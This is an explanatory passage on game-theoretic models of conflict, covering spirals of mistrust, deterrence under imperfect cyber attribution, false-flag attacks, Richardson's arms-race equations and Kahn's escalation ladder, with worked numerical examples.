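The example in the rest of this section uses μ₀ = 0.1, l = 2 and g = 0.5. If π is 0.1, a perceived attack raises B's mistrust from 10 percent to 0.1/0.19, or about 53 percent. B then attacks, because it holds back only if it thinks the chance that A attacked is below 20 percent, the same threshold as before.

A takes this into account before it moves. If it attacks, B will attack too and A will get 0. If A holds back and B is normal, A gets 1 when B sees the move correctly and −l when B does not. If B is bad, A gets −l either way. Holding back is therefore worthwhile if

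(1 − μ)[(1 − π) − πl] − μl ≥ 0,

which is the same as requiring that μ be no higher than

μseq = 1 − l/((1 + l)(1 − π)).

In the example, this is 1 − 2/(3 × 0.9), or about 0.26. A holds back because its initial mistrust is only 0.1. The first-strike gain g is no longer in the formula because B answers any attack. Peace is therefore easier when A and B take turns than when they move simultaneously, as long as π is below g/(1 + l), which is one in six here. If misperception is more common than that, A's fear that B will misread restraint outweighs the advantage of taking turns.

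Kydd's conclusion holds in a single round of this game. In 19 percent of pairs, at least one state is bad and B always attacks. In the other 81 percent, both states are good and B attacks only if it misreads A. Tragic conflicts are 0.081/0.271, or about 30 percent, of the total when π is 0.1, and about 4 percent when π is 0.01.

### Public and private misperceptions

In the repeated version, the same two states take turns moving first. Their types never change, and each state considers only its payoff in the current period.

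Suppose that A holds back in period 1 but both sides see a signal indicating an attack. B's mistrust rises to 53 percent, above the threshold of 26 percent, so B attacks when it leads in period 2. A knows that both a normal B and a bad B would attack after that signal, so it learns nothing from B's attack and its mistrust stays at 10 percent. A answers the attack in period 2 but holds back again when it leads in period 3. B has a 90 percent chance of seeing this correctly. If it does, it knows that A is normal and begins to hold back too. If B misreads the move again, A tries again in period 5. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two normal players always reach lasting peace in this way, because the side whose move was misread has no reason to lose trust.

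If only B sees the signal, A cannot explain B's attack.

| Period | First move | Second mover sees | Second mover's mistrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A holds back | An attack (error) | B: 10% → 53% |
| 2 | B attacks | An attack | A: 10% → 37% |
| 3 | A attacks | An attack | B: stays at 53% |
| 4 | B attacks | An attack | A: stays at 37% |

In period 2, A considers two innocent explanations for what it sees. B may have misread A's first move, or A may now be misreading B's. The chance of at least one error in two moves is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. A's mistrust therefore rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19), or about 37 percent. This is less than B's, but still above 26 percent, so A attacks in period 3. From then on, a normal state would attack just as a bad one would, so further attacks don't change either side's mistrust. The two states fight forever, although A still thinks B is probably normal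 and B thinks A is about as likely to be normal as bad.

This trap is less of a challenge to Kydd than it seems, because it requires B to misread the first move. If B sees that move correctly, it knows for good that A is normal, and it will keep holding back when it leads until A sees this too. In the example, two normal states therefore fall into a permanent trap with probability π, so better information, meaning a lower π, makes the trap rarer.

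### Short memory and recurring conflict

Better information helps much less if states forget how their conflict began. In *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014), the players are successive generations of two groups. Each generation sees only the other group's latest move towards it. It knows how long the groups have been interacting, but not who started the current conflict or whether a mistake caused it.

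A single misreading still starts a run of attacks, since each generation attacks after seeing an attack. But the longer two normal groups have been interacting, the more chances they have had to start fighting by accident. After n periods, the probability that they have done so is 1 − (1 − π)ⁿ. A generation that sees an attack in period n therefore has mistrust of

ρₙ = μ₀/(μ₀ + (1 − μ₀)(1 − (1 − π)ⁿ)).

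The next table works this out for π = 0.1.

| Period | Chance that two normal groups are in conflict | Mistrust after seeing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 53% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 37% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 29% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 24% |

In period 4, mistrust falls below the threshold of 26 percent, so the generation that leads in period 5 holds back even if it has just seen an attack. Peace resumes if the other side sees this correctly; otherwise a new conflict starts. Either way, the next generation knows that a normal group would have held back in period 5, so the calculation starts again and the groups try another truce in period 9.

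The second mover attacks whenever it sees an attack, so the middle column also gives the probability of a hostile second move in each period. The average over the four periods is (10.0 + 19.0 + 27.1 + 34.4)/4, or about 23 percent.

If π falls to 0.01, the threshold rises to 1 − 2/(3 × 0.99), or about 0.33. Mistrust falls below that only when the chance of an accidental conflict reaches 22.9 percent. That chance is 22.2 percent after 25 periods and 23.0 percent after 26, so the groups try a truce only every 26 periods. The second move is hostile about 12 percent of the time, which is the average of 1 − 0.99ⁿ over those 26 periods. Making misperceptions ten times rarer therefore reduces conflict only by about half.

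Even rarer mistakes bring almost no further improvement, because an attack that is almost never a mistake is stronger evidence of hostility, so trust takes longer to return. As π approaches zero, the threshold approaches one third, and the groups try a truce when the chance of an accidental conflict reaches about 22.2 percent. This takes roughly 0.251/π periods, where 0.251 is −ln(1 − 0.222). The average chance of a hostile second move approaches 1 − 0.222/0.251, or just under 12 percent.

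The last two columns below compare this result with Kydd's conclusion by giving the share of hostile second moves that occur between two normal states.

| Misperception rate π | Periods between truces | Normal pairs: periods with a hostile second move | Tragic share, single round | Tragic share, repeated with short memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 23% | 30% | 49% |
| 0.01 | 26 | 12% | 4% | 35% |
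| 0.001 | 253 | 12% | 0.4% | 33% |

In a single round, tragic conflict (conflict between states that would both prefer peace) almost disappears as perceptions improve. With short memory, it still makes up about a third of the conflict at any given time. Kydd's conclusion therefore applies to how often tragic conflicts start, but not necessarily to the share of ongoing conflict that is tragic.

The regular timing of truces depends on every generation knowing the date. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also analyse groups that do not know it. These groups try a truce at random after seeing an attack, just often enough that conflict remains some evidence of hostility. In the example, they do so 24 percent of the time when π is 0.1 and about 3 percent of the time when π is 0.01. The second move is then hostile in 32 and 23 percent of periods, respectively. If each generation remembers any fixed number of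 past signals, the groups still return to cooperation repeatedly, but not on a regular schedule.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky see this pattern in Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought seven civil wars between 1851 and 1902. War returned in the 1940s, partly because Conservatives feared that the Liberals would shut them out of power permanently. In 1957, some of the two parties' most hard-line leaders arranged an agreement to share power. The model fits this history, but so do many other explanations, including real disputes over power. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call for serious empirical work on whether their mechanism is responsible.

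Better evidence supports one part of the argument, that signs of hostility increase hostility in return. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite work by Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues on Serbian radio in Croatian villages. Villages with reception voted more for extreme nationalist parties and had more anti-Serbian graffiti, even though the broadcasts were meant for listeners in Serbia. The finding supports a link between perception and hostility, but it doesn't show that mistaken perceptions keep wars going.

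### How far the assumptions matter

The permanent trap depends heavily on the players ignoring the future. In period 3 of the example, A thinks there is a 63 percent chance that B is normal. Holding back would give A an expected payoff of 0.63 × (0.9 − 0.2) − 0.37 × 2, or about −0.30, compared with 0 from attacking. But there is also a 57 percent chance that B is normal and would learn from A's restraint that A is normal too. B would then hold back in period 4, which would be worth about 0.95 to A. This makes the expected gain in period 4 about 0.54, so A should hold back in period 3 if it gives the next period at least 55 percent of the weight of the present one. If A also counts the peaceful periods after that, a lower weight is enough.

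Kydd found a similar effect in a two-round game. Normal states can sometimes hold back in the first round even when mistrust is too high for peace in a single-round game, because doing so gives them a chance to cooperate in the second.

But patience doesn't guarantee peace. Each side may wait for the other to take the risk, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky exclude patient players partly to avoid such calculations. Cycles can still occur in an extension of the 2014 model in which players care about later members of their own group. Leaders who expect to lose office after one more unanswered attack may also behave much like the model's impatient players.

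Treating a state's type as fixed is a simplification with more mixed effects. If governments change, an old attack is weaker evidence about the current government, which should help rivals leave a trap. But old evidence of good intentions also becomes weaker. Jervis stresses that leaders who support the status quo cannot bind their successors to it. A state that has learned to trust its rival may therefore have to start again after an election or a coup.

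The assumption that bad states always attack makes recovery too easy, because one peaceful move, correctly seen, settles the other side's doubts for good. A real aggressor could hold back for a while to gain trust, or attack in secret and appear peaceful. The 2014 model still produces cycles when attacks sometimes look peaceful by accident, but deliberate deception is a different problem, and an especially serious one in covert conflict, where a quiet year may mean either restraint or an undetected attack.

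### Mediators and shared evidence

A mediator who reduces only misperception may achieve less than expected. In the short-memory example, reducing the probability of misperception, π, from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the time in conflict from 23 to 12 percent, but further reductions have almost no effect. If initial mistrust also falls from 10 to 1 percent, two normal groups try a truce every 3 periods and see a hostile second move only about 2 percent of the time. Acemoglu and Wolitzky therefore argue that mediators should reduce mistrust and misperception together.

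A mediator whose only aim is peace has difficulty reducing mistrust. It would tell both sides not to fight, regardless of what it knew, so they would learn nothing from its advice. Kydd and others have found that a mediator with some bias towards one side can be more useful, because it is sometimes willing to let conflict happen.

A mediator can also help each side learn what the other perceived, making private misperceptions public. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this may be one of the most important functions of international organisations, though they doubt that communication can remove every misunderstanding.

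An accusation alone does not reassure A. Suppose B attacks in period 2 and tells A that it saw an attack in period 1. If a bad B would make the same claim, A's mistrust rises to 53 percent, compared with 37 percent if B had said nothing. The claim rules out a misreading by A, so the only innocent explanation left is that B misread A's move. A's mistrust stays at 10 percent only if A can confirm that B really received the signal. Rivals would therefore need a record that both can check, such as sensor data collected by a third party or joint inspections after an incident.

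States that won't share such evidence can still make trust less risky. Jervis recommends dividing agreements into small steps, so a state loses little if the other side cheats. States can also prepare to absorb an attack, which lowers l. In the short-memory example with π = 0.1, lowering l from 2 to 1 raises the trust threshold from 0.26 to 0.44. The groups then try a truce every 2 periods instead of every 4, and the share of periods with a hostile second move falls from 23 to about 15 percent.

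## Deterring an attacker who may not be identified

In the spiral model, two normal states would stay at peace if they trusted each other. Deterrence matters when one side would gain from an unpunished attack. The simplest model of this situation has one attacker and one defender, who sees only a noisy signal of what the attacker did.

### One attacker and one defender

Game theorists call this an inspection game because early versions dealt with arms-control inspections. The table gives the payoffs in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's version, with the attacker's first in each cell.

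| | Defender holds back | Defender retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker holds back** | 1, 1 | −z, g |
| **Attacker attacks** | x, −l | 0, 0 |

Since x is greater than 1 and z is positive, the attacker does better by attacking than by holding back, whatever the defender does. The defender, like a normal state in the spiral model, prefers to match its rival's move. As before, it notices every real attack, and with probability π it sees an attack when there was none. The example uses g = 0.5, l = 2, x = 2, z = 1 and π = 0.1.

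Suppose the defender retaliates after every alarm. The attacker then gets 0 from attacking and 0.8 on average from holding back, so it never attacks. But then every alarm is false, and the defender would do better to ignore them. If it ignores them, the attacker always attacks, and the defender would do better to retaliate. Neither rule is stable, so in equilibrium the attacker attacks with some probability p*, and the defender retaliates after an alarm with some probability r*.

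Each probability has to leave the other side indifferent between its two options. If the defender thinks that an alarm is real with probability β, it gets (1 − β)g by retaliating and (1 − β) − βl by holding back. These are equal when β is (1 − g)/(1 − g + l), which is 0.2 in the example. Call this threshold β*. As in the earlier false-alarm calculation, the probability that an alarm is real is p/(p + (1 − p)π). Setting this equal to β* gives

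p* = β*π/(1 − β* + β*π).

The attacker gets (1 − r)x by attacking and 1 − πr(1 + z) by holding back. These are equal when

r* = (x − 1)/(x − π(1 + z)).

| False alarm rate π | Attack probability p* | Retaliation after an alarm r* | Chance of retaliation against a peaceful rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% | 56% | 5.4% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 63% | 11.9% |

Doubling the false alarm rate doubles the attack rate and makes retaliation more likely. When false alarms are common, an alarm is weaker evidence of an attack, so the defender would stop retaliating unless attacks also became more frequent. The attacker is also punished more often when it has not attacked, so the defender has to retaliate more often to deter it. If the false alarm rate rises above 50 percent, even retaliating after every alarm fails to deter attacks.

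In both rows, 80 percent of retaliation hits a rival that did not attack, because the defender is willing to strike when it is only 20 percent sure of an attack. Both sides know that they would both prefer peace to this outcome.

Each side's behaviour depends only on the other's payoffs. If the attacker's gain x rises from 2 to 3, the defender retaliates after 71 percent of alarms instead of 56 percent, but the attack rate stays at 2.4 percent. The political scientist George Tsebelis used this logic in 1989 to argue that heavier fines need not reduce crime, because the police would put less effort into enforcement.

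This extreme result disappears, and harsher penalties do reduce attacks, if the stakes vary from case to case and each side knows only its own. The attacker then attacks when its gain is large enough, and the defender retaliates when its own stake is large enough. Neither has to choose at random, although each looks unpredictable to the other.

### Sharing out suspicion

When there are several suspects, the defender also has to decide whom to punish. In the hypothetical case, state A might suspect both B and a third state, C, of sabotaging its training run.

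The model of Baliga and colleagues has n potential attackers. With probability γ, one of them, picked at random, gets a chance to attack. Attacker i knows its gain from an attack, xᵢ, and loses 1 if it suffers retaliation. The defender sees a signal and can then retaliate against any of the potential attackers. If it retaliates against attacker i, it gains yᵢ if i is guilty and loses 1 − yᵢ if i is innocent.

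Both sides use cutoffs. Attacker i attacks if xᵢ is greater than the amount by which attacking raises its risk of retaliation. The defender retaliates against i if the probability that i is guilty is greater than 1 − yᵢ. To calculate that probability, let pᵢ be the chance that i attacks when it has the opportunity, πᵢ the chance that i's attack produces the observed signal, and π₀ the chance that the signal appears when nobody attacks. The probability of guilt is

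βᵢ = γpᵢπᵢ / (nπ₀ + γΣⱼpⱼ(πⱼ − π₀)).

The numerator measures how often i's attacks produce this signal, and the denominator how often it appears for any reason.

Suppose γ is 1, so there is always one suspect, either B or C, with an opportunity to attack. A finds a piece of code that appears in 60 percent of B's attacks, in 20 percent of C's, and 5 percent of the time when nobody attacks. If B and C each use 10 percent of their opportunities, the probability that B is guilty is 0.06/(0.1 + 0.055 + 0.015), or about 35 percent. If C starts using 30 percent of its opportunities, the last term in the denominator rises to 0.045 and that probability falls to 30 percent.

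| Explanation of the same signal | C attacks 10% of the time | C attacks 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| B attacked | 35% | 30% |
| C attacked | 12% | 30% |
| Nobody attacked | 53% | 40% |

If A retaliates only when it is at least one-third sure who attacked, B now escapes punishment on evidence that would previously have led A to retaliate. B therefore has more reason to attack, and its attacks make C less suspect in turn. One state's aggression thus makes all the others bolder, even if they have no dealings with one another.

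This process has a limit because suspicion depends mainly on the attackers' relative attack rates. If B and C both doubled their rates from 10 to 20 percent, B's probability of guilt would rise from 35 to 50 percent and C's from 12 to 17 percent, because false alarms would make up a smaller share of the signals. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model has only one equilibrium.

The result is a reason not to plan for one adversary at a time. The 2018 US cyber strategy concentrated on Russia and China. According to Baliga and colleagues, such a focus encourages other states to attack, which makes Russia and China less suspect and gives them new opportunities to attack too.

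### When better attribution helps

Better evidence does not always reduce attacks. The next table lists Baliga and colleagues' main results, which assume that attackers know how good the defender's attribution is.

| Change in the defender's evidence | Effect on deterrence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Strengthens it | Each alarm is better evidence, and an attack adds more to the risk of punishment |
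| More detection, with identification no worse | Strengthens it | The effect is the same as having fewer false alarms |
| More detection of attacks that point only to the real culprit | Strengthens it | No innocent party comes under suspicion |
| Failing to notice an attack instead of misidentifying the culprit | Strengthens it | The culprit escapes either way, but the evidence against others becomes more reliable |
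| More detection of attacks that are hard to attribute | Can weaken it | The new cases cast doubt on evidence that used to be clear |
| Sharper evidence about attacks that already lead to retaliation | Can weaken it | Evidence without the new detail looks weaker |

An example with Iran as the defender shows how detecting more attacks can backfire. Iran at first misses a third of Israeli attacks, and one type of signal can come only from Saudi Arabia. Iran retaliates when it is at least 75 percent sure of the culprit. It then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones produce the signal that used to come only from Saudi Arabia. Iran can no longer be sure enough who caused that signal, so it stops retaliating after it, and Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. More of the signals that point to Israel now come from Saudi attacks, so Iran stops retaliating after those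 as well, and Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

Better evidence can lead to more attacks even when there is only one suspect. Suppose an alarm sounds after 75 percent of North Korean attacks and 25 percent of the time when there is no attack. With the payoffs in Baliga and colleagues' example, North Korea attacks at 25 percent of its opportunities. The United States then discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses and that appears in a quarter of all attacks. An alarm without the snippet is now more likely to be false, so the United States becomes less willing to retaliate after one. The snippet appears too rarely to deter North Korea by itself, and the attack rate rises to 33 percent.

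A government that wants to strengthen deterrence should therefore start by reducing false alarms. In the hypothetical case, A could test its chips before each training run so that it mistakes fewer hardware faults for sabotage.

### Who gets impersonated

An attacker can also disguise itself as someone else in a false-flag attack, as Russian military intelligence did when it used North Korean internet addresses to attack the 2018 Winter Olympics. Baliga and colleagues extend their model so that one attacker can imitate any of the others. Other things being equal, this attacker prefers to imitate a state that is aggressive, easy to imitate, and easy to detect and identify.

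Aggressive states make good disguises for an attacker because the defender already expects attacks from them. States whose own attacks nearly always leave their signature also make good disguises, because the defender has good reason to take that signature as proof of who attacked. A defender who gets better at identifying one rival can therefore make that rival a better disguise for others. However, an attacker who uses one disguise too often will become a suspect whenever that signature appears.

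False flags may also benefit the state being imitated. Investigators traced both the Titan Rain intrusions of the early 2000s and the GhostNet spying operation uncovered in 2009 to China, but the United States appears to have been very reluctant to retaliate for either. Baliga and colleagues suggest that it feared a false flag, since China's reputation makes Chinese computers an attractive cover for attackers from elsewhere. The same doubt lets real Chinese attackers deny responsibility.

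In the model, the impostor wants only to avoid punishment. But in an interview for Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga pointed out that anyone hoping to start a war between the United States and China would have good reason to stage an attack that looked Chinese. Such an attacker wants the victim to retaliate against the wrong state, so a promise of overwhelming retaliation helps it.

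### The best policy to announce in advance

So far, the defender has decided how to respond only after seeing the evidence. A government can sometimes bind itself beforehand, by publishing a doctrine or giving commanders standing authority to respond. Baliga and colleagues show that under the best such policy, every attacker attacks less often or equally often. The policy makes retaliation more likely after some signals, but not necessarily all.

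In one example, a single attacker has an opportunity to attack half the time. An ambiguous signal appears in a third of cases whether or not there is an attack. A clearer signal appears after half of all attacks and in a sixth of cases without one. A defender that decides case by case retaliates half the time after either signal. That is too rarely to deter the attacker, who takes every opportunity. The best announced policy is to ignore the ambiguous signal and retaliate 75 percent of the time after the clearer one. The chance of an attack then falls from 50 to 25 percent.

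Punishing after the ambiguous signal does not deter attacks, because an attack doesn't make that signal more likely. Such punishment also becomes more wasteful as attacks become rarer.

Under the best policy, the defender also directs its extra threats at the adversaries who are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. A highly aggressive state may attack no matter what the defender threatens, while a threat could dissuade a state that is almost indifferent between attacking and holding back. Threats are also more effective against a state whose attacks are easy to attribute. Richard Clarke and Robert Knake have proposed holding governments responsible for any cyberattack launched from their territory. In the model, this is risky because an attack's apparent origin can be weak evidence of who launched it, as the American investigators of the 1998 intrusions discovered.

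### Tripwires

A government that has announced a policy may still be tempted to ignore it when the time comes. In a long rivalry, the fear of losing future deterrence can make it follow through. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that the United States had to defend California partly because the Soviet Union would not otherwise believe that it would defend Oregon or Florida. A tripwire is a threshold that relies on the same fear. The government responds to any act beyond it because failing to respond would invite worse acts.

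Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe a model of tripwires that Wolitzky developed in 2023. One state decides how much of a disputed resource to take. The other sees a noisy signal of the amount and either accepts the loss or fights. If they meet only once, the first state takes everything, and the second fights after some signals and accepts the loss after others. The first state has no reason to take slightly less because it cannot prove that it did.

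If two states meet repeatedly, a tripwire can keep the first state's claims moderate with little risk of conflict. The second state accepts any claim that appears to be below a threshold and fights over any that appears to be above it. The second state has a reason to fight because, if it ever lets a claim that appears to be above the threshold pass, both states switch to a more hostile relationship.

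The threshold must be set so that a moderate claim rarely appears to cross it but a larger claim is much more likely to. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the threshold is three standard deviations above the agreed claim, noise alone makes the claim appear to cross it about 0.13 percent of the time. If the first state increases its claim by one standard deviation, the chance rises to about 2.3 percent, about 17 times as high. Since even this chance is small, the states must also care enough about the future for a small risk of lasting hostility to matter.

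Tripwires work only if both states see the signal. If only the second state sees it, the first cannot tell when the second has ignored an alarming signal. In equilibrium, the first state keeps to its share, so the second knows that an alarming signal is probably due to chance. The second state is therefore tempted to ignore it, and the first can foresee this and claim more. Wolitzky shows that, for a large class of strategies, the second state then gets nothing from the relationship.

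If a state detects covert sabotage by itself and does nothing, its rival cannot tell whether the state was patient, afraid or unaware of the attack. Shared evidence would make the state's threat to retaliate credible and prevent misunderstandings, because each side could see whether the other had kept its word.

### Assigning blame and claiming strength

A victim that knows who attacked it may still prefer to say nothing. When Israel destroyed a Syrian nuclear facility, Syria did not immediately admit that it had been attacked, let alone blame Israel. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) explains such choices with a "blame game". The attacker in this game is either vulnerable, meaning that the victim can hurt it by exposing it or hitting back, or not vulnerable.

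Let v be the probability that the attacker is vulnerable. The victim gains b by blaming a vulnerable attacker, loses C by blaming an invulnerable one, and loses n by doing nothing, for example because of public anger. Blaming is worthwhile if vb − (1 − v)C is greater than −n, which requires

v > (C − n)/(b + C).

If b is 2, C is 4 and n is 1, the victim should assign blame when v is above 50 percent. If public anger raises n to 3, the threshold falls to 17 percent. A government under pressure to act may therefore accuse a rival on much weaker grounds.

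Edwards and colleagues are even less optimistic than Baliga and colleagues about better attribution. They conclude that it rarely benefits the victim, since knowing the culprit does not help if the culprit is invulnerable. But unequal attribution is dangerous, because a state that cannot identify its attackers is likely to become a target and may strike first because it has little to lose. Peace is more stable if both sides improve their attribution.

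Another problem for deterrence is that attackers may not know how strong the defender is, since a government cannot easily prove that it has a powerful cyberweapon. An article in War on the Rocks points out that demonstrating one can weaken the threat, because rivals respond by fixing the vulnerability it exploits. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, ask whether claims of strength alone can deter an attacker. Their model has one attacker and a defender that may be strong or weak and can claim to be either without penalty.

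Completely honest claims are impossible in equilibrium, because some defenders would always gain by lying. Claims can still carry some information if strong defenders always claim strength and weak ones sometimes bluff. In an example from an earlier version of the article, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019), such claims reduce the probability of attack from 77.2 to 71.5 percent.

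With the example's parameters, an attack is less likely after the defender admits weakness (about 41 percent) than after it claims strength (about 87 percent). In this equilibrium, a defender that has claimed strength retaliates whether or not it sees an attack, so the attacker gains little by holding back. A defender that has admitted weakness retaliates only after an alarm, so the attacker has more reason to hold back.

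In a second example, claims raise the probability of attack from 26.0 to 72.9 percent, but the defender does slightly better. It makes fewer mistaken strikes, and more of the attacks come when it is strong enough to gain from retaliating. Welburn and colleagues call this "anti-deterrence". The benefit depends on the generous assumption that a strong defender recovers 90 percent of its losses by retaliating and that the attacker never hits back.

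### When the innocent hit back

The main weakness of these models is that they leave out counter-retaliation. In the inspection game and in the models of Baliga and colleagues and Welburn and colleagues, the interaction ends once the defender retaliates. The formulas treat a strike on an innocent state as a fixed loss, although that state's reply is the most important part for a study of spirals.

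Edwards and colleagues include possible retaliation by the accused in the cost of assigning blame, C. The same shortcut works in the inspection game. Suppose an innocent rival hits back and the defender loses 1 point, so that g falls from 0.5 to −0.5. With a 10 percent false alarm rate and no other changes, the defender retaliates only when at least 43 percent sure, up from 20 percent. The attacker exploits this caution, and the attack rate rises from 2.4 to 7.0 percent.

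Mistaken retaliation falls only from 5.4 to 5.2 percent. The attacker's payoffs have not changed, so the defender must still retaliate after 56 percent of alarms to keep the attacker in check. The defender's fear of a spiral therefore increases attacks and barely reduces mistaken strikes, each of which now draws a reply.

But a fixed loss does not reflect how long the exchange will last. A mistaken strike can lead to the conflict traps of the spiral model, and the innocent state's reply gives the defender a new attack to interpret. A harsh policy that looks best when the exchange ends with the defender's retaliation could therefore do more harm than good if wrongly targeted states respond. This caveat applies especially to Baliga and colleagues' finding that adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's arsenal always strengthens deterrence, while adding a milder one can weaken it.

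Models with fixed roles also leave out how a conflict could spread. Baliga and colleagues consider what might happen if every state could both attack and retaliate. Suppose B attacks A, and A wrongly blames C and strikes it. If C can identify A, it may hit back, bringing a third state into the conflict. If C cannot tell who struck it, it may do nothing, so poor attribution could act as a "firewall" against wider escalation. But C would still have suspects and, by the logic of shared suspicion, might blame whichever state attacks most often. Poor attribution would then redirect the conflict instead of stopping it.

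## Replies that grow: arms-race equations and escalation ladders

In a game with only two moves, a mistake can start a feud but can't make it escalate beyond both players defecting in every round. Real governments also choose how hard to hit back, and in the hypothetical case B answered A's attack with a somewhat larger one. Models of escalation therefore need replies of different sizes.

### Richardson's equations

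In 1919 the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson described an arms race with two equations. If x and y are the armaments of states A and B, then

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h.

The left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which a state builds up its arms. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, and α and β measure how much expense and fatigue hold it back. The last terms, g and h, stand for each state's grievances against the other and are negative if that state is content.

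The race settles if αβ is greater than kl. If B adds one unit of arms, A eventually adds k/α units, and B then adds another (k/α)(l/β) units. When this product is below 1, each round of reactions is smaller than the last, and A's arms approach (βg + kh)/(αβ − kl). When it is above 1, the reactions grow, and two states with grievances arm without limit.

Suppose α, β, g and h all equal 1. Each state ends up with 2 units of arms if k and l are 0.5, and with 10 if they are 0.9. If they are 1.1, the arms race never levels off.

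Errors are especially dangerous near the limit. If two states with coefficients of 0.9 both overestimate each other's arms by 20 percent, they react as if the coefficients were 1.08, and the race no longer stops at 10 units. A brief scare can also start a race. If k and l are 1.5 and both grievance terms are −1, two states with 1.9 units each will gradually disarm, but if a scare raises them to 2.1 units each, they will keep arming.

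Richardson's equations allow arms to grow without limit, which no state can sustain, and they treat states as reacting automatically instead of making choices. Smith, in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that Richardson was not specific about what the variables referred to. Scholars could therefore apply the equations to many kinds of rivalry, but they have to decide what the variables mean before they can test them. The stability condition is more useful for explaining what makes a rivalry escalate out of control than for predicting how a particular one will develop.

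### A chain of replies

The same condition appears in a simpler model of separate attacks. A state's response ratio is the size of its reply divided by the perceived size of the act it answers. Suppose A perceives an attack of size 1 that never happened, and both sides see every later act correctly.

If both sides have a response ratio of 0.8, the replies to a false alarm of size 1 are 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and so on. They add up to 0.8/(1 − 0.8), so the false alarm causes real damage of 4. If both sides have a ratio of 1.2, the tenth reply is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, and the first ten replies add up to about 31.

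When the ratios differ, with a for A and b for B, the exchange dies out only if ab is below 1. Total damage is then a(1 + b)/(1 − ab).

| A's ratio | B's ratio | Product | Total damage after one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 24 |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.05 | Grows without limit |

One restrained state can therefore end a spiral even if the other always hits back 50 percent harder. But the restrained state has to accept an unequal exchange. In the third row, A inflicts damage of 15 and B only 9, although B did nothing to start the conflict. B's government may find that hard to justify at home.

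Both sides can also escalate a conflict while trying to calm it. If each means to return 90 percent of the harm it suffered but overestimates that harm by 25 percent, each reply is 1.125 times as large as the act it answers. People in laboratory experiments similarly overestimate the force they receive.

Forgiveness lowers the average reply. If both sides have a ratio of 1.2 but let a third of attacks pass at random, the next reply averages 0.8 times the attack before it, and expected damage is again 4. Much greater damage is still possible, because the exchange reaches a tenth reply, of size 6.2, about 1.7 percent of the time.

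False alarms may also recur. Suppose that each turn brings a 10 percent chance of a new false alarm of size 1, which the state adds to what its rival actually did. With a ratio of r, the average reply settles at 0.1r/(1 − r), which is 0.1 if r is 0.5, 0.4 if r is 0.8, and 1.9 if r is 0.95. Constant hostility can therefore persist between two states that always reply with less than they perceive, if r is just below 1.

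### Kahn's ladder

These calculations assume that both sides can measure every act on the same scale. In *On Escalation* (1965), the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn ranked hostile acts on an "escalation ladder" of 44 rungs in seven groups, with a threshold between each group and the next. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Managing Crises in the Information Age* (2022) lists all the rungs.

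| Group | Rungs | Threshold above it | What changes at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis manoeuvring | 1–3 | Don't rock the boat | States accept the risk of a real crisis |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | Nuclear war is unthinkable | People begin to believe that nuclear war could happen |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | No nuclear use | A state openly uses nuclear weapons |
| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | Central sanctuary | Attacks reach a superpower's homeland |
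| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | Central war | Limited strikes give way to general war |
| Military central wars | 32–38 | City targeting | Cities become deliberate targets |
| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | None | |

Rung 1 is an "ostensible crisis", in which a government's threat to escalate isn't quite believable. Rung 8 covers harassing acts of violence, which states may carry out through clandestine or unattributed channels, according to *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, an unofficial copy of Kahn's text on the Baloogan Campaign Wiki. Much covert sabotage would therefore belong on this rung. Rung 12 is a large conventional war.

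At rung 15 of Kahn's ladder, "barely nuclear war", a nuclear weapon goes off by accident or without authorization, or a government pretends that this is what happened. According to New Statesman, the ladder became famous largely because nuclear weapons appear on it so early. At rung 31, two states trade nuclear reprisals tit for tat, and rung 44 is "spasm or insensate war". Language models still use Kahn's vocabulary in simulated crises.

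In excerpts collected by the Hudson Institute, Kahn describes the escalation ladder as a list of options, with many paths from a minor crisis to all-out war and no need to follow any of them. In *The Concept of Escalation*, Kahn (1970) argues that either side in a limited conflict could usually win by making a greater effort, provided the other did not match it, and that this effort might be small compared with what it would gain. Each side holds back mainly because it fears that the other will react or overreact.

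A false alarm weakens this restraint. A state that mistakes an accident for an attack thinks its rival has already escalated, so it sees less to gain by holding back. Kahn believed that people could learn to check first. He thought that around 1960 most audiences would have favoured responding massively to a Soviet strike that destroyed New York, without investigating or contacting Moscow. By 1965, the overwhelming majority wanted the president to use the hotline.

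Kahn also urged states to preserve existing thresholds, because they are hard to restore once broken. The line between using and not using nuclear weapons was the clearest threshold. But he also warned, in a passage quoted by The New York Review of Books, that a side desperate to settle without any risk of harm will probably get "a very bad bargain".

Kahn, as quoted by War on the Rocks, defined "escalation dominance" as having "marked advantages in a given region of the escalation ladder". In a book published after he died in 1983, he set a stricter standard for the United States, under which Soviet leaders should always prefer conciliation to further escalation. In the reply model, a state seeking dominance is trying to push its rival's response ratio to zero. Success would stop a spiral, but a state punished by mistake would have to accept the punishment. Two rivals also can't both dominate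 the same rungs, and if both try, they create the arms race that Richardson described.

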